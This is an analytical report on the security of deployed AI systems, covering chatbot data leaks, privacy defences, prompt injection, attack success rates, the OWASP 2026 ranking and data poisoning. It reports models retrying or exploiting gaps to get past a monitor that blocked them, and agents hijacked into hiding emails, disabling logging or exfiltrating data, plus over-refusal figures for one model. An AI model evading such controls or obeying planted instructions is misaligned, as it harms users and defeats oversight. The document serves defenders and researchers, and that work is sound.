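Logs hold the same private details in bulk, and sometimes include text the user doesn't see. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that models can repeat personal data from a prompt in their reasoning, the working text before the answer, even when their stated policies forbid it. The experiments used invented personal data, but a company that records a real assistant's reasoning could store an extra copy of each customer's details.

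In early 2026 a security researcher gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that offers models from several companies. According to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*, a wrong setting in Firebase, a Google service for building apps, let outsiders into the app's database as if they were authorised users. The researcher checked the totals by analysing about 60,000 users and more than a million messages, some of which concerned suicide. The app stored the conversations itself, so the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played no part in the failure. DCOD's *Fuite massive* (2026) credits the story to the news site 404 Media and reports that more than half of the iPhone apps the researcher examined had a similar flaw.

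The second case involved 302.ai, another company that sells access to many models. Cybernews' *AI aggregator leak exposed sex doll support chats and 18 million files* describes a storage area that anyone on the internet could open. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates. Cybernews thinks a wrong setting was highly likely to be the cause and has no evidence that criminals copied the data. Its researchers found the files in early August 2026, and the company closed access a month later, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. Nobody outside the company knows how long the files had been open before the researchers found them.

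Both exposures were ordinary misconfigurations that a perfectly secure model would not have prevented. The same was true of the exposure at Bondu, which makes AI-powered stuffed toys. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that anyone with a Gmail account could read more than 50,000 conversations between the toys and children. One wrong setting can expose far more conversations than anyone has extracted from a model, but these cases don't show what share of all leaks misconfigurations cause, because researchers who look for open databases are likely to find them.

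### What employees paste into outside services

The 302.ai files included logs from a manufacturer's customer-service chatbot, so the manufacturer's customers lost control of their data through a company they may never have heard of. Employees can expose data in the same way by pasting work documents into a chatbot their employer hasn't approved. Samsung banned generative AI tools on its devices in 2023 after its engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT. Pasting alone doesn't make the text public, but the outside service may keep it, show it to staff who review conversations, use it for training or lose it in a breach. The employer can't check or delete anything it doesn't know about.

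Reliable figures are scarce. In IBM's 2025 *Cost of a Data Breach* report, one in five organisations said they had suffered a breach involving unapproved AI. The Ponemon Institute did the research for IBM, which sells security products, by interviewing people at 600 organisations that had already had a breach. The figure therefore doesn't measure the risk for an average company, and it depends on interviewees knowing which tools their colleagues used.

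### What each defence costs

| Defence | Route it narrows | Main cost | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Memorised training data | Computing, and some useful repetition | Passages that occur once or in many wordings |
| Differential privacy | Memorised training data and membership inference | A less capable model and more computing | Anything outside the protected training stage |
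| Document-level permissions | Retrieved documents | Keeping the index in step with staff and customer records | Documents the user may read but should not pass on |
| Short retention | Logs, memories and stored conversations | Lost evidence and lost training material | Recent records and copies held elsewhere |
| An approved AI service with a contract | Staff pasting | Fees, and checks on the supplier | Whatever staff still send to other services |

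Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. Deduplication takes little computation compared with training, but a program that looks for exact matches will miss versions of a contract that differ only in the names. Some developers also block answers that exactly match training text. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that even a perfect filter of this kind fails if the user asks for a small change of style.

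Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two training datasets that differ in one record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible resulting models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The inequality must also hold with the two datasets swapped. Adding or removing one record can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), apart from a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the record would have no influence, and at ε = 2 the limit is a factor of about 7.4. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data, studying the model can raise this to at most about 88% (7.4 ÷ 8.4), ignoring δ. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak, although real attacks may achieve far less than it permits.

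Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far any one example can move the weights and adding random noise to each update. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team tested about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. But the model answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a standard Gemma model of the same size, and Google says its general ability is similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

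The guarantee also treats repeated sequences as separate records, and some documents could enter VaultGemma's training up to seven times. For seven identical copies of a sequence, the standard rule multiplies ε by seven, to 14. At that value, the limit on how much the copies can change the probability of an output is a factor of more than a million. Differential privacy therefore works much better on deduplicated data.

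The bank could apply the method only to its own fine-tuning, which would protect the customer transcripts but not anything the base model had already memorised. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama model scored 79.5% on a test with three possible answers after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 46.2% with ε = 3 and 48.3% with a looser ε of 8. A bank that wants a useful assistant may do better to leave the transcripts out of training and retrieve the few records it needs.

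Retrieval is safer than training in one important respect, because the bank can set different permissions for each customer. The search software should check the customer's permissions, not its own, before it fetches a document. This makes every search a little slower, and someone has to update the index whenever a document's permissions change.

Short retention limits how much a breach exposes, though it doesn't prevent one. If the bank stores 10,000 conversations a day and keeps them for a year, an intruder could take 3.65 million. With a 30-day limit, a single copy of the database would contain 300,000. An intruder who stayed for a month, about as long as 302.ai's files remained open after their discovery, could collect 600,000. The bank also has to apply the limit to every copy of the data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026)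 treats collected, inferred and remembered information as separate states, each with its own retention questions. For instance, deleting a chat log doesn't delete a memory that the assistant wrote from it.

Deleting records too soon also makes intrusions harder to investigate. OpenAI noticed the intrusion into Hugging Face six days after it ended, so a company that deleted its records after seven days would already have lost those from the first day. The bank could keep conversation text briefly and a smaller security log of times, accounts and tool actions for longer.

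## How are deployed systems attacked, and how well do defences hold?

A deployed model reads text from people its operator has no reason to trust. Because that text is mixed with the model's standing instructions, the model cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Developers mark where the standing instructions end and a user's message or a retrieved document begins, and they train the model to prioritise the standing instructions. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a document, but nothing in the model's design prevents it from doing so.

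Engineers largely solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models that leaves them as useful. For example, a customer may ask a bank's assistant to complete a form by following the notes printed on it, so the assistant has to take instructions from a document. The website Superalign reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

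### From a planted email to a missed deadline

In 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public indirect prompt injection contest with several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of its scenarios in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* A user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has arrived. The assistant calls a tool that returns recent messages, including one from the attacker that looks like marketing. It contains instructions to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack the assistant does both and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary, so the user misses the deadline.

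The attack was harmful because the assistant could change the status of messages, a permission it didn't need to write a summary. With read-only access it could still have left out the deadline, but the email would have stayed unread in the inbox, where the user might have noticed it. In most scenarios, the organisers counted an attack as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user.

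Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* reports a similar case from Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point. An unnamed company used agents to search its security logs for signs of intrusion. Attackers used a free-text field in a web request to tell the agent to stop logging one address for ten minutes, and it did. An agent can look for intruders in the logs without having permission to switch logging off. The account is second-hand, so it is more useful as an illustration of the risk than as evidence of how common such attacks are.

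### When the user is the attacker

A deployer can suspend the account of a user who attempts a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim.

Direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats it separately from jailbreaking, as an attempt to override higher-priority instructions, such as a bank's rule that its assistant should discuss only banking. OpenAI's jailbreak tests included attackers that adjusted their approach over several messages, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models. The tests covered the model alone, without the filters that OpenAI adds to its products.

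A model that refuses more attacks may also refuse more harmless requests. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection reports that its open model, Beam, refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with only 81.5% of harmless ones. Because Reflection publishes the weights, an attacker can also train the model to stop refusing, without needing a jailbreak.

### Agents with more access than they need

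An agent has excessive permissions when it can do more than its task requires, or keeps its access after the task ends. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an older class of software flaws that let someone act without authorisation. An attacker can influence the agent through prompt injection, and the agent's permissions determine what the attacker can make it do.

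Companies often leave idle AI agents with access to their systems. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents with an unsigned web request. Of all the agents, 19% used keys and tokens that never expired. Arrakis counted exposures rather than attacks, and only among its own customers. Some of the idle agents may run only once a quarter.

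Attackers also plant instructions in the components that developers add to agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study by the security company Ox Security of 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the agent skills (packages of instructions that teach an agent a task) that the study flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and none ran code when installed. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss them.

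### Attacks on an agent's memory

An injection can outlast the conversation if the agent saves the planted text in its memory and retrieves it in later sessions. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant to summarise an attached invoice, and hidden text in the invoice makes the assistant store a note that the customer wants every message copied to an address the attacker controls. Weeks later, the customer asks the assistant to send a message about a disputed payment, and the assistant also sends a copy to the attacker.

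As with data poisoning, the attacker acts once, and the attack has no effect until a relevant request arrives, so a test confined to one session would miss it. But the bank can delete the note without retraining, and the note usually affects only one customer, unless several share a memory store.

Reports from late 2026 describe memory attacks mainly as research demonstrations. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers don't yet use the technique widely. He recommends recording where and when each memory originated, letting unverified memories expire, and having a person approve irreversible actions such as payments.

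### What the success rates measure

Developers now publish attack success rates for their models, but the rates depend heavily on who attacks and how often. The table covers only indirect injection. The Claude results come from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and are for models with extended thinking and, except where stated, without additional safeguards.

| Test | Attacker | Model | Success per attempt | Success with repeated attempts |
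|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's public contest | 464 people | 13 models, mostly from 2025 | 0.5% to 8.5% | From 13 of 37 scenarios to all of them |
| Gray Swan benchmark, reported by Anthropic | 1,130 stored attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Same benchmark | Same attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Larger Gray Swan benchmark, reported by OpenAI | 1,810 stored attacks | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
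| Coding test by Anthropic | Automated attacker trained against earlier models | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| Browser test by Anthropic | Professional testers' attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
| Same browser test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards | Same attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios |

The benchmark figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra. Both companies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed within 15 attempts in 20.0% of cases on Anthropic's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's, so OpenAI's set appears to be harder. But OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards switched on, which may have lowered its failure rate.

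Repeated attempts matter because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 95% chance in 300. A model that resists 99% of attacks can therefore still be an easy target for someone who can keep trying.

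Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* puts that model's failure rate at 4.7% after one strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Successes cluster in the weaker scenarios, as they did with Hu and colleagues' backdoor. In Anthropic's coding test, the 0.56% rate is about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. If all 40 scenarios had been equally weak, about 27 would have failed at least once, but only 13 did. This clustering helps attackers as well as defenders, because an attacker who finds a weak scenario can keep using it.

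An attacker can also send the same text to many people. At a 0.2% success rate per attempt, an email that 10,000 assistants read would hijack about 20 of them. Fewer would be hijacked if the provider noticed the first cases and blocked the message.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. But that bound applies only to the attackers who took part. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained against its own models. In a copy of the contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A low success rate for human contestants is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do.

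### Training a model to resist

A developer can train a model on successful injections and reward it for ignoring them and finishing the user's task. OpenAI used GPT-Red to do this for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests. OpenAI reports that Astra lowered the indirect rate to 0.21%. Based on its own tests, the company also says that training against GPT-Red left ordinary capabilities unaffected.

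Training a model on more attacks does not always make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of one small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. On 40 tasks the researchers chose for their weakness, the copy trained on the larger collection was hijacked by new attacks in up to 19 cases, compared with up to 11 for the other copy. The larger collection apparently contained many rewordings of the same few tricks. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested, though 40 tasks is a small sample.

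The researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding new techniques, and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Standard attacks on the resulting models succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. Resistance doesn't have to make an agent less useful, since one model completed slightly more ordinary tasks after the training (64.95%, up from 61.86%).

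Testing a defence only against a fixed list of old attacks does not show how well it will hold against attackers who adapt to it. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

### Filtering what the model reads

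A filter examines a document or a tool's result before the model acts on it. The deployer can add one without changing the model and update it as new attacks appear. In Anthropic's coding test, a filter reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. For Claude Mythos 5, it reduced the success rate only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

How much a filter disrupts an agent's work depends on what it does with suspicious documents. If it discards the whole document, the agent may lose information it needs. Help Net Security describes a test in which a filter called PromptGuard stopped slightly more attacks than the specially trained model, but the agent behind it completed only 16.19% of users' tasks while under attack. An attacker could exploit this to disable a service, for instance by adding suspicious text to every invoice that a company's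 agent processes.

Attacks also reduce an agent's usefulness when it has no filter. *INFUSE* (October 2026), an academic benchmark, tested attacks on undefended agents built on a range of models and reports that a judging model classified 19.6% of these runs as compromised. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% under attack. A deployer considering a filter should compare the task completion rate with the filter to both figures.

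No attacks succeeded in Anthropic's browser test when the model was protected by two layers of defence. One flagged malicious text before the model used it, and the other blocked dangerous actions afterwards. Without these layers, the model failed in 11 of the 129 scenarios, so the result is strong evidence that layers help. However, Anthropic chose the scenarios, and even if they had been a random sample of real situations, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% (at that rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 5%).

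### Limiting what the system may do

A permission limit restricts what a fooled model can do, provided that ordinary software enforces the limit and the model cannot change it. It doesn't make the model harder to fool. Blockchain News describes one such limit in ChatGPT. If software detects that the agent is about to send conversation data to a third party, the software shows the user the data and blocks the transfer unless the user agrees.

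Microsoft developed a more general approach called FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a way to prevent indirect injection through information flow control. The software labels each piece of data by source and sensitivity, keeps the labels attached as the agent works, and checks them before each action. It can then stop text in a stranger's email from determining where a customer's account history is sent, however convincing the email is.

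CaMeL, a research system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives a rough idea of how much a defence can reduce an agent's usefulness. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before the system reads any outside text. A second model extracts information from outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the plan and checks each action against rules. The system completed 77% of tasks on a standard benchmark with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The additional failures tend to be on open-ended tasks, such as "do whatever this email asks", where the plan depends on the untrusted text.

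A simpler limit is to require the user's approval before certain actions. OpenAI gave its agents a written policy on when to ask, and tested them on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. The policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data exfiltration was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These tests measured the agents' own mistakes, not their resistance to injection attacks. The policy also works only if the model follows it, so it offers less protection than a block in the software. In addition, people who see dozens of approval requests a day may stop reading them.

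Limits on an agent's actions also have to be strict enough to prevent harm. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that was running a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the minimum the system allowed, and cancel another customer's order. The price limit worked as designed, but it was too low to prevent the loss. When OpenAI published the result in July 2026, the new safeguards were still being tested.

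### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, shows how long a repair can take in a widely used product. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and put private data from those documents in a web address. The employee's software then contacted that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. Cross (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link.

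Copilot needed permission to read both outside email and internal files, since that is largely its purpose. The leak also required a path for its answers to reach an outside server without anyone's approval. Closing that path would have stopped this leak even if the model had still followed the planted text.

Aim reported the flaw, EchoLeak, in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Four months is a long time for a flaw that anyone able to send an email could have exploited, but the fix protected every customer at once, without their having to install anything. Microsoft disclosed the flaw in June and said no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is a confirmed vulnerability in a real product, but no theft is known. François Deruty of the security company Sekoia told Clubic that defences have since adapted, but that he thinks the principle behind the attack still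 works.

### Can permission limits contain a poisoned model?

Many limits on deployed systems also work against a model corrupted during training, because the software checks the action regardless of its cause. If the machine running Hu and colleagues' backdoored agent could connect only to approved addresses, the agent would still issue the command to download the attacker's program, but the download would fail. The same restriction would stop the hidden tool call in *SilentCall* if it sent data to an unapproved address.

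Other deployment defences do much less against backdoors. An input filter looks for suspicious text, but the trigger for Hu and colleagues' more successful backdoor was an ordinary file path. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, but a backdoor can work without such instructions. A written confirmation policy depends on the model following it, which a corrupted model may not do, so the software has to enforce the approval step.

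Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't prevent an attack that uses only the permissions the agent needs for its task. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a planted instruction tells it to insert a security hole. A poisoned model could do the same without the instruction. The agent needs permission to edit the code, and the edit may look like a reasonable repair. The damage comes later, when the company runs the program, which may have access to every customer record. Restricting the agent's network connection doesn't help then, because the program runs with its own permissions. The company would have to review and test the code as if a stranger had written it, and limit what the finished program can access.

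A capable model may also look for ways around the limits. OpenAI placed models in tasks where a second model had just blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured control. Astra made no such attempt. Deployers therefore need to test the control itself, including against the model it is meant to restrain. Neither model was deliberately poisoned, so the test doesn't show how hard a poisoned model would try.

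Bad advice is even harder to contain, because it involves no action that software could block. The bank can stop its assistant from moving money and let it send messages only to a customer's registered address. But a poisoned model could still tell a customer that a genuine fraud warning was a mistake, and the customer might then approve the payment.

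## What do recorded incidents and expert rankings show?

A laboratory test can show that an attack works, but not how often anyone tries it on a real company. Security teams judge that from records of past incidents and the opinions of people who defend these systems. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance, combined the two in the third edition of its widely used Top 10 for LLM Applications, released in August 2026. Practitioners' votes alone had decided the order of the earlier editions.

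### How OWASP ranked the risks

Hundreds of AI security experts helped develop the new edition, according to OWASP (2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs, a security software company, that the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases, which list flaws in particular products, and from a database of harms involving AI. The team then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, he said, because the project leaders didn't want a single unusual year to override the judgement of so many practitioners.

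The table shows the final order and the comparisons between the vote and recorded incidents that Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Respan (2026) report from the document. Both companies sell security testing.

| 2026 rank | Risk | What it covers | 2025 rank | Vote compared with incidents, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's wishes | 1 | First in the vote, outside the ten by incidents |
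| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaching someone with no right to it | 2 | Close agreement |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Models with more tools, permissions or freedom than they need | 6 | Close agreement |
| 4 | Supply chain | Tampered or untrustworthy outside components | 3 | – |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data or training | 4 | – |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs or block a service | 10 | – |
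| 7 | Misinformation | False output that people or software rely on | 9 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of standing instructions and tool descriptions | 7 | – |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attacks on the search index behind retrieval and memory | 8 | – |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Software that uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | – |

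Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place because excessive agency moved above them both. Neither has necessarily become less dangerous, since the ranking is only relative.

The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection came first. If OWASP had simply averaged positions, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would have scored

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

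If sensitive information disclosure came second on both measures, combining positions would have given it a score of 2 and first place. OWASP therefore probably combined scores instead, which let a large lead in the vote offset a low incident count. If both scores used the same scale, prompt injection's lead over any rival in the vote had to be more than a third of its deficit against that rival in the incidents. With equal weights, the lead would have had to exceed the whole deficit. First place therefore depends partly on how much weight OWASP gave each kind of evidence.

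The ranking also doesn't show whether training or deployment deserves more attention, because OWASP wrote it for people who build applications and its categories mix the two. According to Respan, the poisoning entry covers pretraining and fine-tuning data but also material added for retrieval, which a deployer can delete in minutes. Its fifth place therefore doesn't reflect the risk of poisoned training data alone. The supply chain entry covers base models and training data as well as deployment platforms.

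The voters were not a random sample of the people who defend AI systems, and companies that sell AI security products sponsor the project. Practitioners also read about many of the same public incidents that end up in databases. So when the vote and the incidents agree, as they do on excessive agency, each confirms the other less strongly than it would if they were independent.

### Why prompt injection has so few records

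Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Invicti goes further and says that low counts mean the defences are working. But a low count can't show this by itself, because it depends on much more than defence:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share someone notices × share someone reports × share filed under prompt injection

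Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts and 1% succeed. If victims notice half of the successes and report a fifth of those, and a database files half of the reports under prompt injection, it will list five prompt injection incidents. It will also list five if attackers make only 500 attempts against much weaker defences and 20% succeed.

Vulnerability databases are an even poorer measure of the number of attacks, because each record describes a flaw rather than an attack. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, would count once whether attackers had used it against no companies or a thousand. The count can also rise because security teams search harder and find more flaws to publish.

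Some developers' tests in 2026 give OWASP's explanation some support, as the best-defended models resisted more than 99% of single attempts. But the incidents in OWASP's collection happened before August 2026, and many of the products involved would have used older models. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, people found successful attacks on all 13 models. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with defences strong enough to push the practitioners' top risk out of the incident top ten.

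Limits on agents' permissions could have prevented harm even where the models were weak. However, Arrakis found that many companies leave forgotten agents with live access, which suggests that such limits are far from universal. OWASP makes the claim only about "mature teams". If defence is the main reason for the low count, companies with weaker defences should suffer many more successful injections, but they are also the least likely to notice them.

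Another possible reason is that databases file incidents by their consequences. EchoLeak began with instructions planted in an email, so it fits under prompt injection. It also fits under sensitive information disclosure, because private data leaked, and under excessive agency if Copilot had more access than it needed. Under the 2026 list, it could also count as improper output handling, which now covers software that automatically fetches web addresses from a model's answer. If a classifier gives each record only one label and usually chooses the harm, prompt injection will look rare while disclosure and excessive agency look common.

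Poor reporting could have the same effect. The victim of an indirect injection is often the user, who may see an ordinary-looking answer. A company that finds the problem can fix it on its own servers without telling anyone. If the company announces a leak, it may not give the cause, perhaps because its logs didn't keep the planted text. The press learned through a security company about the security agent that stopped logging an address on an attacker's instructions, but the victim wasn't named, so a database would have little to record.

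Attackers may also simply make few attempts. A criminal who can buy stolen passwords doesn't need to work out which sentence will fool a particular assistant. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What else should be true | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Attempts are frequent, and weakly defended companies suffer far more successes | Attempts, blocks and successes at companies with different defences |
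| Filing by consequence | Many incidents filed under disclosure or excessive agency began with an injection | A second reading of OWASP's records that labels cause and consequence separately |
| Poor reporting | Companies' logs contain successful injections that no public database lists | An independent audit of a random sample of logs |
| Few attempts | Attacks are rare even against undefended systems | The number of planted instructions in a random sample of the text that agents read |

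The easiest test would be to reread OWASP's records. If the records describe the cause, researchers could use a random sample of 400 to estimate the share of incidents that began with an injection to within about five percentage points.

The companies that run assistants and filters hold the data on blocked attacks. A useful published figure would have to include how many messages the company checked, how many it blocked, how many of those a person confirmed as attacks, and how many attacks got through and caused an action. The number blocked would be misleading alone, because a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would report a million blocked attacks for every billion messages even if nobody had attacked. Figures from before and after a company introduces a defence would be especially helpful. If confirmed attempts held steady while successes fell sharply, that would directly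 support the defence explanation.

Nobody has published such data on the scale needed, so the low count is weak evidence about how dangerous prompt injection is. Filing incidents by consequence probably explains part of the low count, because a successful injection usually causes disclosure or unwanted actions, and both rank highly among recorded incidents. But ordinary access mistakes also expose data, so the totals can't show how much this filing lowers the count.

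### Errors that are easy to record

Misinformation, by contrast, received few votes but appears in many incidents. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while many recorded failures involve no attacker. In those cases, the model was wrong and a person or another program relied on its output.

Such failures are also easy to record. When a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented, a judge may describe the mistake in a public ruling, and nobody has to investigate how an intruder got in. Mend.io, which sells security products, says the incidents show that failures without an attacker are the most expensive. But a count of incidents doesn't measure cost, so it can't support that claim.

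Most of these failures are accidents, so they don't belong in a comparison of security risks. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports a flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

### Poisoning that nobody records

Poisoning may be undercounted even more than prompt injection. After an injection, an investigator may find the planted instructions in an email or a log, but a trained model contains no such text, and ordinary tests usually miss a backdoor. Before a case can enter a database, someone has to see the bad behaviour, rule out an ordinary mistake or an injection, trace it to the training data and publish the result. The claims about DeepSeek and the Pravda network have not passed the tracing step.

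Suppose each real case has probability *d* of ending up in a database. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases leave no record at all is

(1 − *d*)*ⁿ*

If *d* is 50%, even five cases would leave no record only about 3% of the time, so an empty database would be good evidence that poisoning is very rare. If *d* is 1%, 300 cases would leave no record about 5% of the time, so an empty database would be compatible with anything from no cases to a few hundred. Nobody knows *d* for poisoned training data, but it is probably lower for backdoors with rare triggers than for poison that visibly damages every answer.

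This calculation shows only that a lack of records doesn't rule out widespread poisoning. The same is true of any attack that is hard to detect, even one nobody has ever tried. Attackers also have reasons to choose other methods. The group that tampered with LiteLLM used a stolen token to reach companies' passwords within hours, whereas someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a model that might not have learned the behaviour. To estimate how common poisoning is, researchers could search a random sample of popular datasets and models for planted material, though they would still miss anything their tools can't detect.

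Classification errors could also distort the count. If OWASP's classifiers wrongly put 1% of the 6,639 records under poisoning, they would add about 66 false cases, which might outnumber the real ones.

### Other collections and a survey

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset from June 2026, contains 7,725 incidents, almost the same number as OWASP's collection. Both draw on public vulnerability databases and may share many records, so the similar totals don't independently confirm each other. The dataset also combines real incidents with research demonstrations. These prove that an attack is possible, but counting them as incidents overstates how often attacks happen.

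Each entry in the dataset is marked as curated, reviewed or automatic, so researchers can check whether a pattern holds without the less carefully checked ones. An entry can also have several OWASP labels, so the labels can cover both its cause and its consequence. However, this means the category totals can add up to more than the number of incidents, so they can't be read as shares of a whole.

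OWASP also publishes quarterly round-ups of selected cases. According to Claw Times, the round-up for the first months of 2026 describes eight incidents, including a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the attackers used Claude to find and exploit weaknesses. Securing the agencies' own AI systems might not have helped, because AI was the attackers' tool. For the following quarter, OWASP chose six cases to show how coding tools, browser agents and other integrations can expose a company. These cases help defenders understand how attacks work, but the number of cases doesn't show a trend because the editors decided how many to include.

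MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, has case studies of both real incidents and exercises. Its poisoning cases include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages within a day of its launch in 2016, after users fed it similar material. They also include PoisonGPT, a 2023 exercise in which a security company altered an open model to state a false fact and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misleading name. People learned about Tay because the damage was obvious and about PoisonGPT because the company announced it, but they would not learn about a successful hidden backdoor in either of these ways.

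Surveys can capture incidents that never become public, if respondents know about them. IBM's 2025 survey covered 600 organisations that had breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% (about 78) reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% (about 48) didn't know whether they had had one. With so few cases, a breakdown by type of attack would be very uncertain.

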